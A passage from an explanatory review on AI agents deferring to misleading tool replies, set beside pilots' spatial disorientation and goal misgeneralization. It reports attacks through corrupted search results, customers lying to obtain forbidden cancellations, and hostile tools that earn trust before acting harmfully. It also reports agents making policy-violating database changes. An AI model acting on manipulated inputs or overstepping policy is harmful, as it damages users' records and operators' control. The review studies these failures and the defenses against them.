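| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

HotpotQA questions require facts from several pages, and the scores measure word overlap with the correct answer. The FEVER task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim. Scores for FEVER and arithmetic measure accuracy.

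In every row, agents did worse with misleading replies than with none. The last column, which is calculated from the published scores, partly supports the argument that deferring to the tool is reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B answered so few questions correctly on its own that it would do better trusting search even if search misled it on nine tasks in ten. GPT-4o could answer many questions alone, so it would do better without search if more than about a fifth of tasks had misleading results.

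The scores probably overstate how often the agents believed something false. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 steps when the search misled it, so it may often have run out of steps while still looking. On FEVER, guessing among the few possible labels would score above 11%, which suggests that many runs ended without a usable verdict.

Wrong passages also lowered scores when they were plausible and on the same topic, rather than obviously irrelevant. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 on HotpotQA with such passages, compared with 22.3 with no evidence. It did much better, scoring 39.1, when only the first search returned misleading passages and later searches returned correct ones.

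Greater ability won't necessarily solve the problem. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) tested agents that used a graph neural network as a tool. Such a network classifies items partly by their links to other items. Stronger language models adopted its output more completely and gave up better answers of their own, so deferring did them no less harm than it did weaker models. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models generally adopted fewer false replies, though not with every tool. Human-factors researchers call a similar tendency in people to defer to machines automation bias.

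### Prompts and repeated checks

Yang and colleagues tested three added instructions on six models. "Compare" told the agent to weigh a reply against what it already knew. "Verify" told it to seek independent evidence, using a different query or calculation, when a reply conflicted with its knowledge. "Disclose" told it to report conflicting evidence to the user. The table shows how often agents adopted false replies and, in brackets, how accurate they were when replies were correct.

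| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

"Verify" offers the best balance because it reduced adoption with all three tools, with almost no loss of accuracy. The measured benefits for search are slightly inflated because the instructions also changed which questions led agents to the false results. On matched questions, "compare" lowered adoption by 5.3 points and "verify" by 4.0.

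Qwen3-30B accounted for almost all of the drop in search accuracy under the "compare" instruction, falling from 90.7% to 71.5%. It received false results on only 204 of 418 questions under "compare", compared with about nine in ten without the instruction. The model had probably stopped searching for many answers it didn't know.

The search experiment was a harsh test of the instruction to verify because the follow-up query also returned false results. In ordinary use, another website would often have the right answer, so the instruction might help more.

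Zhang and colleagues tested a check that did not rely on the agent's judgement. It fetched each search result twice and passed it on only if at least half of the distinct words across the two versions appeared in both. Otherwise, the agent saw a message that nothing had been found. When 70% of results were corrupted, the check passed 106 of 1,279 results, none of them false.

The check must also have discarded most of the correct results. If 30% of results are correct, two independent fetches are both correct 9% of the time, close to the 8% that passed. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.9 points from the check, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.8 because it could answer too few questions without the evidence. Nearly all of Qwen's gain came from questions it could answer without a tool.

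Comparing two fetches catches errors only when the errors vary between fetches. The altered search results in Yang and colleagues' study contained the same false answer every time, so this check would probably have missed them.

Zhang and colleagues also warned agents that tool replies might be unreliable, but this raised scores by only 1.4 to 5.7 points. Longer and more hesitant reasoning at the first step was associated with failure rather than recovery, which suggests that an agent can express doubt about evidence and still follow it.

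### Labels, training and steering

Search providers could attach a reliability rating to each result. When Yang and colleagues labeled false results "low" and told six models to consider the label, average adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With the label "high", it was 74.9%. With a numerical rating of 0.10, adoption was still 71.5%. If the models read that rating as a 10% chance of being right, they should usually have preferred any answer they already knew. Labels had no clear effect unless the instructions mentioned them.

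Further training helped less than the prompts did. The team trained Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B in several ways on search examples:

- Training on successful runs, including some that resisted false results, lowered Qwen's adoption by 4.5 points but raised GPT-OSS's by 9.7 and Gemma's by 4.4. All three became less accurate with correct results.
- Training on pairs of responses, with resistance as the preferred one, lowered adoption by 4.8, 1.4 and 1.1 points. Only Qwen's reduction was clearly larger than chance variation.
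- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers changed adoption by between −2.5 and +2.4 points, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero.

The team also trained a smaller model, Gemma-4-12B, to match a teacher model's answers to both correct and false search results. Its accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and its adoption rate rose slightly.

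The experiments were small, with 258 example runs for the first method and 327 pairs for the second. Qwen generated the examples for both methods, which may partly explain why it benefited most. The results are weak evidence that training on a larger scale would not help.

The models' internal activity did differ between false calculations and correct ones. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, on cases where the model had accepted the tool's reply. Given a randomly chosen correct case and a randomly chosen false one, the probe ranked them correctly at least 99% of the time. Useful information can be present in a network without determining what the network does, as with the Pong agent that had extracted the ball's position but acted on the frame counter.

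To use that information, the researchers computed the average difference between the activations for false and correct replies. They multiplied this difference by a strength α and added it to the model's activations while it wrote its answer. On 100 arithmetic problems with α at 0.25, Qwen3-30B's adoption fell from 58% to 45%, and its accuracy with false replies rose from 23% to 29%. With α at 1, adoption fell to 3%, but the model got only 10% of problems right even when the replies were correct.

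Gemma-4-31B responded differently. An α of 0.25 cut its accuracy with false replies from 17% to 7%, while an α of −0.5 raised it to 36%. The added difference is therefore not a simple control for distrust, and developers would need to test its effect on each model.

### Errors that leave the database wrong

Agents notice faults much more often when the tool returns an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into tools over 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message and in 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detect wrong values. Prompting agents to check after every call did not close the gap between the two kinds of fault, so an instruction to verify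 may not be enough.

Some tools give no error message even when the agent breaks a rule. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the cancellation tool checks that a booking exists and then cancels it. It doesn't check whether the airline's policy forbids the cancellation, because the policy is only in a document that the agent has to follow. The tool's acceptance and the customer's account of the booking are the local cues. The policy and the booking record make up the global state, and the agent can read both.

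Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran GPT-4o mini on all 50 airline tasks, five times each. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. This figure doesn't separate failures caused by trusting a tool or customer from those caused by misreading the policy. Rerunning the task helps little, because the agent succeeded in 29.6% of runs but passed all five runs on only 8.0% of tasks, and the operator had no sign from a failed run that a retry was needed.

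### How deterministic gates work

Reddy and colleagues put short programs called gates between the agent and the tools that change the database. When the agent proposes a change, a gate reads the tool's name, the details of the request and the current database, and applies one policy rule. If the request breaks the rule, the gate blocks it and returns the reason to the agent. Otherwise, the request goes through unchanged. Gates are deterministic, so the same request and database always produce the same decision. They use no language model and cannot change the database.

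Suppose a customer says she booked an hour ago and is entitled to a refund, but the record shows she booked last week. An agent that believes her may cancel the booking. A gate compares the recorded time with the policy and rejects the request, however convincing her story is.

| Gate | What it requires | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | The fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken allow it | 161 of 161 |
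| Read before writing | The agent has read the record in this session | 70 of 90 |
| Baggage | The free allowance is right and no bags disappear | 2 of 42 |
| Passenger count | The number of passengers stays the same | 9 of 9 |

A block counts as correct if the benchmark's own solution also avoids the blocked change. By this measure, the baggage gate's blocks were nearly always wrong, so a deterministic rule can make mistakes consistently.

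Even so, the four gates together raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second set of 15 runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, and on the other 24 the change was small enough to be due to chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one run out of 16.

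A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also attempted forbidden changes. The gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has repeated the test.

Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. Its record of correct blocks supports that, but their other evidence is weaker. When they removed it from a set of five gates, success fell by only 2 points, and removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. Even removing the passenger gate, which never wrongly blocked a change, raised success. A correct block prevents damage, but the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task. In one task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five runs.

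The explanation that comes with each rejection may have helped the agents, as well as the block itself. The researchers did not test whether a stronger prompt about the same rules would achieve as much. They used the same tasks to write and test the gates, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

### What gates cannot check

A gate can enforce only rules that a program can decide from the request and the database. It can confirm that a passenger bought insurance, but not that she is ill. Rules that depend on legal interpretation, an ambiguous request or human judgement need another kind of check. Any error in the records the gate reads also carries over into its decisions.

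Gates add little where the tools already enforce the rules. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, a forbidden request causes an error and changes nothing. The success rate was 57.8% with gates and 62.5% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A gate cannot catch a change that the agent never proposes. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a test of agents that manage calendars, notes, reminders and email, found missing, incomplete or misdirected changes in 95.4% of failed runs. The agents often produced plausible intermediate work without updating the application correctly. The booking that was never cancelled is one such failure, and catching it requires reading the record after the action.

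*Outcome Monitors* (2026) adds a program that checks each tool result against known constraints, such as relationships that must always hold, and warns the agent when one is broken. With these warnings, agents completed more tasks on two benchmarks, but the program was worse at detecting faults outside the constraints it had learned. The paper also describes a real system that treated a saved error page as ordinary content and produced a confident, invented analysis. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

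Designers of such checks need to consider more than the tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a scientific tool collection called ToolUniverse, traces these failures to the whole chain of agent, connecting software, web service and tool. A correct result can lose an important warning on its way to the agent, or the agent can ignore the warning.

The check also has to test the fact in question. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, the evidence was physically implausible because the locations did not fit together. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that doesn't assess locations and took its approval, another local cue, as proof.

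### Tools that earn trust before causing harm

An attacker may also control a tool and let it behave well until the agent relies on it. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation of 1,970 such episodes with matched safe cases. Their defence estimates the risk of the agent's next action by examining it together with the whole interaction.

The paper scores defences out of 100, penalizing both accepting harmful actions and refusing safe ones, so a defence that refuses everything gets zero. The paper's own defence scored 84.2 on cases similar to its training data and 56.9 on unfamiliar kinds. This drop is a serious weakness because an attacker can choose a method the defence has not seen.

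A tool's good record offers little protection against this kind of attack. Learning from earlier reports worked well for GPT-5.6 Luna in the urn experiment because the reporter's accuracy stayed the same. With a hostile tool, the same learning would raise the agent's trust before the harmful action. A gate checks only the proposed action, so the tool's earlier good behaviour cannot influence it, but it blocks only actions that someone has thought to forbid.

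## What do studies of pilots and other people show about the same conflict?

A pilot flying in cloud can judge whether the aircraft is level by the motion they feel or by the attitude indicator. The felt motion is the local cue. The global state is the aircraft's real attitude, which the indicator shows throughout the flight. The conflict between the two came to light in the First World War, when air forces lost pilots in aircraft that had nothing wrong with them. Research on it is therefore much older than any test of a learned agent.

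### How the inner ear misleads a pilot

The inner ear senses rotation with fluid-filled rings called the semicircular canals, as Stott (2013) explains in *Orientation and disorientation in aviation*. When the head turns, the fluid lags behind and bends a soft membrane, which signals to the brain how fast the head is turning. This signal is accurate for the short movements of everyday life, but in a long, steady turn the membrane slowly springs back and the sense of turning fades. When the turn stops, the membrane bends the other way, and the person feels a turn in the opposite direction.

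The canals also miss slow rotations. In the laboratory, people notice a rotation lasting less than 10 seconds only if it reaches a speed above 2.5° per second. Duran's *Spatial Disorientation*, a US Federal Aviation Administration guide for pilots, puts the threshold at about 2° per second. At 1° per second, an aircraft could roll 30° to the left in half a minute without the pilot feeling it. If the pilot then sees the indicator and quickly rolls level, the canals register only the second movement, so the pilot feels banked to the right although the aircraft is level. This illusion is called the leans because pilots tend to lean towards what feels upright.

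The sense of gravity doesn't correct the error, because in a balanced turn the force on the pilot still points straight down through the seat. Stott points out that an accelerometer would give the same reading, so this part of the problem is not a defect of the ear. Birds have the same difficulty, and falconers know that a hooded bird will not fly. Both need to see something outside, but in cloud the pilot has only the instruments, so instructors teach pilots to obey the indicator and wait for the false feeling to pass. The same approach follows from the weighting formula.

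### An experiment with airline pilots

Van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues (2020), in *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, tested whether the illusion affects people who read the indicator as part of their job. Eighteen airline pilots each flew 36 runs in a six-legged motion simulator at Delft University of Technology.

In a typical run, the autopilot flew straight and level while the pilot did a distracting task on a tablet. Over 60 seconds the simulator tilted 3.5° to one side, too slowly to feel, while the display still showed level flight. The display and the outside view then went black for 33 seconds. An alarm signalled that the autopilot had switched off, and two seconds later the simulator tipped back upright, fast enough for the pilot to feel a roll. One second after that movement ended, the indicator reappeared, and the pilot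 immediately had to use it to roll level. The simulator was upright and still by then, so a wrong response could not be a reflex to continuing motion.

The researchers counted an error when the pilot moved the control column more than 1° in the wrong direction.

| Felt motion | What the indicator showed | Runs per pilot | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A roll to one side | A 30° bank to the same side | 20 | 3.9% |
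| None | A 30° bank | 4 | 6.9% |
| A roll to one side | A 30° bank to the other side | 4 | 19.4% |
| A roll to one side | Level flight | 4 | 0.0% |
| None | Level flight | 4 | Not reported |

In 20 of 24 runs, the roll the pilots felt matched the bank the indicator showed. The researchers included so many matching runs to make the pilots trust the motion.

The logistic model for the robot with the lamp and the plan can give rough weights for the indicator and the felt roll. With no felt roll, pilots were right in 93.1% of runs, so the indicator's weight is ln(0.931/0.069), or 2.6. An opposing roll reduced the log-odds of being right to 1.4, which gives the felt roll a weight of about 1.2. With these weights, the model predicts errors in 2.2% of runs when the two cues agree. The observed rate was 3.9%, which implies a weight of only 0.6 for the felt roll. The indicator therefore had roughly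 two to four times as much influence as the felt roll.

Even a weight of 1.2 is not clearly too high for pilots who had to hurry. The indicator was always right, but pilots in a hurry read it correctly only about 93% of the time. The felt roll had matched the bank five times out of six, which would justify a weight of ln 5, or 1.6. Checking the indicator again would have been better than relying on either cue, but the researchers had told the pilots to respond at once, to imitate acting under stress. The pilots quickly corrected their errors, and none led to a dangerous situation.

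Seven of the 18 pilots made an error the first time the roll opposed the indicator, and none did the fourth time. The number who made errors without any felt motion also fell, from two to none, so some of the improvement may come from practice at reading the display. Nobody has tested how long the improvement lasts.

Error rates did not differ significantly with experience. Pilots with under 5,000 flight hours made errors in 18.8% of the opposing runs, and those with over 10,000 hours made errors in 20.0%. The groups had only eight and ten pilots, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

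### Why the zero matters

No pilot moved the column the wrong way in any of the 72 runs with a felt roll and a level indicator. Pilots who acted on feeling alone would have made the same mistake in these runs as when the indicator showed an opposite bank, so they must have read the instrument. With only 72 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%, but that is well below the 19.4% seen with an opposite bank.

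The indicator's design may explain how a pilot can look at it and still turn the wrong way. On the usual type, the aircraft symbol stays fixed and the horizon line tilts opposite to the bank, so in a left bank the line slopes down to the right. People tend to treat the moving part of a display as the thing they control, so a hurried pilot can mistake the tilted line for the aircraft's wings. A pilot who already expects a right bank is more likely to make that mistake. A level line indicates level flight under both readings, so a pilot with a false expectation has no tilt to misread.

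The false feeling therefore did most of its harm by changing how pilots interpreted the indicator. The weights above summarize the results for the banked runs as a competition between the feeling and the indicator, which leaves out this mechanism.

People without flight training behave differently. In *In-flight Spatial Disorientation Induces Roll Reversal Errors when Using the Attitude Indicator*, Landman, Davies and colleagues gave forty non-pilots similar motion cues in a real aircraft. According to van den Hoed and colleagues, the non-pilots turned the wrong way in 58% of trials when the indicator showed an opposite bank and in 63% when it showed level flight. The two rates did not differ significantly, which suggests that many of these people acted on the motion rather than the instrument.

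But the error doesn't require motion. *Expectation Causes Misperception of the Attitude Indicator in Nonpilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2020) used a stationary simulator and manipulated only what participants expected. When participants expected the opposite bank from the one shown, they made errors 75% of the time.

Training could explain the pilots' lower rates, but so could their slower responses. They responded after about 2 seconds, compared with about half a second for non-pilots in a similar experiment. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of skill at reading the indicator from the effect of taking more time to read it.

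### When the pilot never notices a conflict

For *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, Dixon, Clark and Endsley (2026) interviewed 13 pilots with a median of 6,000 flight hours. Eleven said training helps pilots recognize disorientation, mainly because they learn when to expect it. Once the pilots realized something was wrong, they typically turned to the instruments and worked out what the aircraft was doing before making any correction.

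The illusion continued even after pilots recognized it. One pilot described a pull to the left that could last 15 to 30 minutes in cloud and needed repeated small corrections. Dixon and colleagues conclude that training helps before an episode and with the final recovery of the aircraft, but has little influence on what happens in between.

The pilots also said that demonstrations lack surprise, and one explained that "you know it's coming." We should therefore be cautious about the Delft result, because by the fourth opposing run the pilots had good reason to suspect the motion.

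The interviewees estimated that an episode of disorientation usually goes unnoticed for 1 to 15 seconds. That is weak evidence, since they could not have timed a mistake while unaware of it. The study also recruited only pilots who remembered being disoriented, so it excluded those who never noticed or who died as a result.

Stott argues that those missing cases are the dangerous ones. Once a pilot notices the leans, they are distracting but seldom a risk to safety. Stott cites a survey of UK military accidents from 1983 to 2002. In 85% of the disorientation accidents, the pilot still had not recognized the problem by the time the crash was inevitable. Half of the accidents involved distraction.

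In 2009 a helicopter approached a North Sea oil platform on a dark, foggy night. Both pilots were looking for the platform's lights while the nose gradually rose to 22°. Flying at that angle feels the same as level flight, so the pilots judged the lights against a false horizontal. They thought they were well above the platform and about to overshoot it. Instead, the helicopter hit the sea 300 metres short, though everyone survived.

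The instruments showed the true attitude, but the pilots weren't monitoring them. These pilots are more like the customer-service agent that never queries the database than the pilots in the Delft experiment, where the procedure directed every pilot to the indicator. A pilot who doesn't look at the instruments won't notice that they contradict what he feels, so learning to trust them over the feeling will help only if something prompts him to look.

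General improvements in safety seem to have done little to reduce disorientation accidents. Between 1983–1992 and 1993–2002, the overall accident rate for UK military helicopters fell from 4.1 to 2.4 per 100,000 flying hours, but the rate of disorientation accidents stayed at 1.0.

Stott therefore recommends using ordinary simulators to give pilots heavy workloads in risky situations, such as a take-off into cloud, instead of machines that reproduce strange sensations. Van den Hoed and colleagues see more value in training with motion, though they also suggest placing their procedure in more realistic scenarios. Neither study shows that its preferred training reduces accidents.

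### What makes people look at an instrument

Psychologist Christopher Wickens's SEEV model predicts where an operator will look from four factors, whose initials give it its name:

- **Salience** is how much something stands out.
- **Effort** is the cost of looking there, such as a long eye movement.
- **Expectancy** is how often the operator expects new information there.
- **Value** is how much that information matters to the task.

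An operator guided only by the task would direct attention according to expectancy and value, but salience and effort can draw it elsewhere. For example, a pilot may not notice a slow roll because the line on the attitude indicator moves so gradually, while a flashing light on another panel catches the eye.

Expectancy and salience are hard to separate because instruments that change frequently are often eye-catching too. In the 1950s and 1960s, John Senders had people watch several dials and press a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They looked more often at the dials with faster-changing pointers. Senders explained this with the sampling theorem, under which a signal must be sampled at least 2W times per second to be reconstructed, where W is the highest frequency it contains. He proposed that people learn how fast each dial changes and divide their looks accordingly.

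Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested whether people were instead responding to movement at the edge of their vision. Thirty-three students watched six dials on a screen in one-minute trials. In half the trials, the screen showed only the area around their gaze, so they could see only one whole dial at a time.

The frequencies of the six dials added up to 1.2 cycles per second, so perfect reconstruction would have taken 2.4 looks per second. It would also have required 2 more looks per second at a dial for each extra cycle per second in its frequency. The students' rate rose by only 0.47 looks per second with a full view and 0.095 with the window. They therefore sampled far less than the theorem requires even with a full view, and with the window they barely favoured the faster dials. They detected 46.8% of the crossings with a full view and 31.1% with the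 window.

Much of what looked like learned expectancy was therefore a response to visible movement. Expectancy still had some effect, because even with the window, the students favoured the faster dials more by the end of each minute. They had little time to learn, since the dials changed places between trials. Senders gave some people up to 30 hours of practice, and professional pilots have far more, so expectancy may affect both groups more than it affected the students.

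Salience helped in this task because fast pointers crossed the limit more often. It hurts performance when the important change is slow or quiet, so Eisma and colleagues recommend that designers make the elements critical to the task stand out.

### Salient cues in ordinary judgement

Salience also affects decisions that involve no motion or time pressure. In *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, Platzer and Bröder (2012) gave 67 students a fictional murder case with ten suspects. "Invalid" in the title means less valid, not worthless. The students memorized each suspect's coat, top, trousers and bag, then learned how many witnesses agreed on each item the murderer had worn. They then had to decide from memory which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty.

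The witness counts, which the students had to use from memory, stood for the global state. The local cue was the look of the clothes in the pictures. A separate test had shown that the coat stood out most and the bag least. For one group that saw pictures, the coat was also the most valid clue. For another, the order was reversed, with the bag most valid and the coat least. Two more groups learned the same kinds of clues in words.

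The researchers compared each student's choices with several strategies. One of these, "take the best", uses only the most valid clue that differs between the suspects. In the group whose most striking clue was also the most valid, 12 of 17 students chose this way. In the group whose most striking clue was the least valid, 5 of 17 did, while 9 combined several clues. Those 5 students took longer to decide, which suggests that ignoring the most striking clue required effort.

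This is moderate evidence that people are more likely to use poorer clues when those clues are salient. The difference between the reversed group and the other three was only just significant (p = 0.046), and no student in the reversed group relied on the most striking clue alone. Combining clues isn't necessarily an error, since the log-odds rule also combines them. But six of the nine who combined clues were best described by a rule that counts all clues equally, regardless of how many witnesses supported each one.

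Salience can also influence which facts people collect before they decide. *Salience effects in information acquisition* (Bröder, Scharf and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with 250 people, who saw recommendations from several brokers about two stocks. One recommendation for each stock was hidden, and participants could reveal one of the two before choosing. Printing a hidden item in a darker colour made people more likely to reveal it.

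An existing preference had a stronger effect than the colour. Between 66% and 75% of the time, people opened the item about the stock that already looked better. The two hidden recommendations came from equally reliable brokers, so following the darker print did no obvious harm, but it would matter more if the less visible item were the better source.

A cue can also seem convincing because it is extreme, even when there is little evidence behind it. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguish the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it is, from its weight, which is how reliable it is. They found that people's confidence depends too much on strength and too little on weight.

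Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Three heads in three tosses give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Ten heads in seventeen tosses give the same odds, because heads again outnumber tails by three. The three straight heads feel like stronger evidence because every toss agrees. Similarly, the intensity of a pilot's feeling of bank is a poor guide to its reliability.

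### Automation bias

Human-factors researchers have also documented the opposite error, in which people trust a machine over better evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events it did not announce. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other gauges, which were always right, showed otherwise. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

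In that experiment, the aid's message was the local cue, and the condition of the simulated aircraft was the global state, which participants could check on the gauges at any time. The error differs from the leans only in that people give too much weight to a machine instead of a bodily feeling. In both cases a person neglects a better source that is available, as language-model agents do when they accept false tool replies.

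"Trust your instruments" is bad advice when a pilot applies it to a single broken indicator. Five of the 13 pilots in Dixon and colleagues' study reported that they had been disoriented by an instrument that later proved faulty.

Distrust of machines can be a problem too. Ten of the pilots commented on how accurate a future disorientation alarm should be, and all ten considered false alarms the most damaging fault. The most experienced, with 19,050 flight hours, said that pilots start to ignore or disable a warning that goes off too often. An aid's past errors can therefore make people ignore it even when it's right.

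### How far the comparison with learned agents goes

The Delft experiment includes most of the conditions in the four-condition design for testing learned agents. It lacks runs with felt motion but no indicator, so it can't show how well pilots would do by feel alone.

Researchers who test agents could usefully borrow the idea of the run with a level indicator. In a two-door conflict test, a robot might go to the lamp's door because it ignores or misreads the plan. Researchers could add trials in which the lamp is lit but the plan clearly shows the robot staying where it is. A robot that ignores the plan would still go to the lamp. If the robot stays put in these trials but goes to the wrong door in the others, it is more likely to be misreading the plan than ignoring it.

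Pilots and game-playing agents also seem to come to rely on a cue in a similar way, because it has usually led to the right action. The roll that pilots felt usually matched the bank, and the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the training levels. Exposure to conflicts reduced the errors, in the pilots within four runs and in the agents when more of their training levels had the coin elsewhere. This similarity in behaviour doesn't show that people and networks learn by the same mechanism.

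The inner ear is the clearest difference between pilots and learned agents. No language model or game-playing agent has semicircular canals, and nothing in their tests corresponds to a sensation that persists for minutes after the pilot knows it is false. Robots are a partial exception, because a robot aircraft with only an accelerometer would confuse a balanced turn with level flight for the same physical reason as a pilot, though it would not have the canals' fading signal.

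Pilots also differ from learned agents in their training. They have spent their lives on the ground, where the felt direction of gravity is reliable, and were then explicitly taught why it fails in the air. A robot policy trained only on demonstrations has neither that lifelong habit nor the explanation. Language models can receive written warnings, as pilots do, but a warning alone may not be enough for either. The Delft pilots had learned to trust the instrument long before the experiment, and some still made the error on their first opposing run.

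The Delft error rates are also much less certain than those from tests of agents, because researchers can repeat a conflict thousands of times with a frozen agent, but a pilot can meet it for the first time only once. The 38.9% error rate on first exposure is therefore based on 18 responses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 61%. More trials per pilot would not narrow this interval, because the pilots would already have begun to learn by the later trials.

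## Which training methods make agents robust to misleading cues?

In the two-feature example, the cues never disagreed during training, so nothing in training favoured the better one. The most direct remedy is to train agents on cases where the misleading cue is wrong. If such cases are scarce, developers can change what training rewards or which parts of the input the network can use. Each method requires developers to know something in advance, and each can teach an agent to ignore a cue that is usually right.

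### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains an agent on levels that a program generates at random from a fixed range of layouts, colours or physical properties. If the levels often separate the misleading cue from the goal, the agent learns to follow the goal. If they rarely do, following the cue lowers the agent's average reward very little, and training may never correct it.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many distinguishing levels an agent needs. They built a version of the earlier cheese maze with the cheese usually in the top left corner. The corner is the local cue, and the cheese's position, which the agent can always see, is the global state. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, which had the cheese elsewhere, from 0.001% to 10% of training, then tested the agents only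 on levels of that kind.

With domain randomisation, agents ran to the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of the training levels. In a second maze, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to teach agents to go to the cheese instead of the dish. A share that works in one environment may therefore be far too small in another.

### Minimax regret training

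Minimax regret training changes the mix of levels as the agent learns. An agent's regret in a level is

regret = best achievable score − agent's average score.

A second program, the adversary, looks for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. Suppose the agent always runs to the corner, and a longer route to the cheese earns a lower score.

| Level | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
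|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

If 1% of levels have the cheese elsewhere, the agent averages 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and a perfect agent would average 0.899. The difference is only 0.008, so ordinary training puts little pressure on the agent to change. If the adversary raises the share to half, the agent averages 0.45 and a perfect one 0.85, a difference of 0.40, which is 50 times as large.

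The adversary chooses levels with high regret rather than low scores because some levels are impossible. If walls surround the cheese, every agent scores 0, so an adversary that selected for low scores would keep choosing that maze even though no agent could learn from it. Regret in that maze is 0 because no agent could score higher, so an adversary that selects for high regret leaves it out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about these approaches, for scores between 0 and 1. Training seldom finds a perfect policy, so they assume it may stop anywhere within a small distance ε of its target. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than ε, some policy within ε of the best average score still pursues the wrong goal. The corner-running agent is such a policy when ε is 0.01. By contrast, if a policy's worst regret is within ε of the minimum, it scores within ε of the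 best on every possible mix of the levels.

The second theorem assumes an adversary that always finds the levels where the agent's regret is highest. An agent that ignored the cheese would then face only distinguishing levels until it learned to look for the cheese. However, the guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of regret and doesn't show that real training will find such a policy.

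In practice, the adversary keeps a store of levels and replaces those with low regret. One method, robust prioritized level replay, can store only randomly generated levels. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. The team paired each method with two ways of estimating the best achievable score. The practical estimate is the highest score the agent has reached in that level. The ideal estimate comes from solving the maze with a separate algorithm, which is rarely possible outside simple games.

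In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while domain randomisation failed. The most capable combination, ACCEL with the ideal estimate, was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

The third environment, keys and chests, exposed a weakness in the practical estimate. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent that has only opened one of the three chests in a level has a recorded best of one, so its estimated regret is zero although it could have opened two more. The adversary then fails to select the levels the agent needs. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation in this environment.

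The adversary also can't work without distinguishing levels to select. When training contained none, replaying old levels could not produce any, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a further experiment, edits that could make this change prevented the failure even when the original share of distinguishing levels was zero.

Developers can use this method without knowing the misleading cue in advance, but they need a simulator that can produce cases where the cue misleads and a reward that is correct in those cases. Such a reward is easy to define for reaching cheese in a maze but hard to define for a customer-service agent. If the reward counts a polite "your booking is cancelled" as success, the adversary will find no regret when the message is false. The method also takes extra computing because the adversary has to play levels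 just to estimate their regret. In theory, it reduces ordinary performance by at most ε. The tests used new mazes but only familiar ways of separating the cheese from the corner or dish, so they don't show whether agents would resist a new kind of cue.

### Rewarding actions that depend on the instruction

Recordings of robots are harder to rearrange than mazes. People usually collect them by repeating one task in one scene, so a picture of the scene is often enough to predict the instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on simulated kitchen tasks with the instructions hidden. It succeeded 44.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same policy trained with instructions.

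*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) derives a limit on how much a policy loses in training by ignoring the instruction. The limit is the entropy of the instruction given the scene, which measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the policy has seen the picture. If a scene comes with one instruction 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, the entropy is

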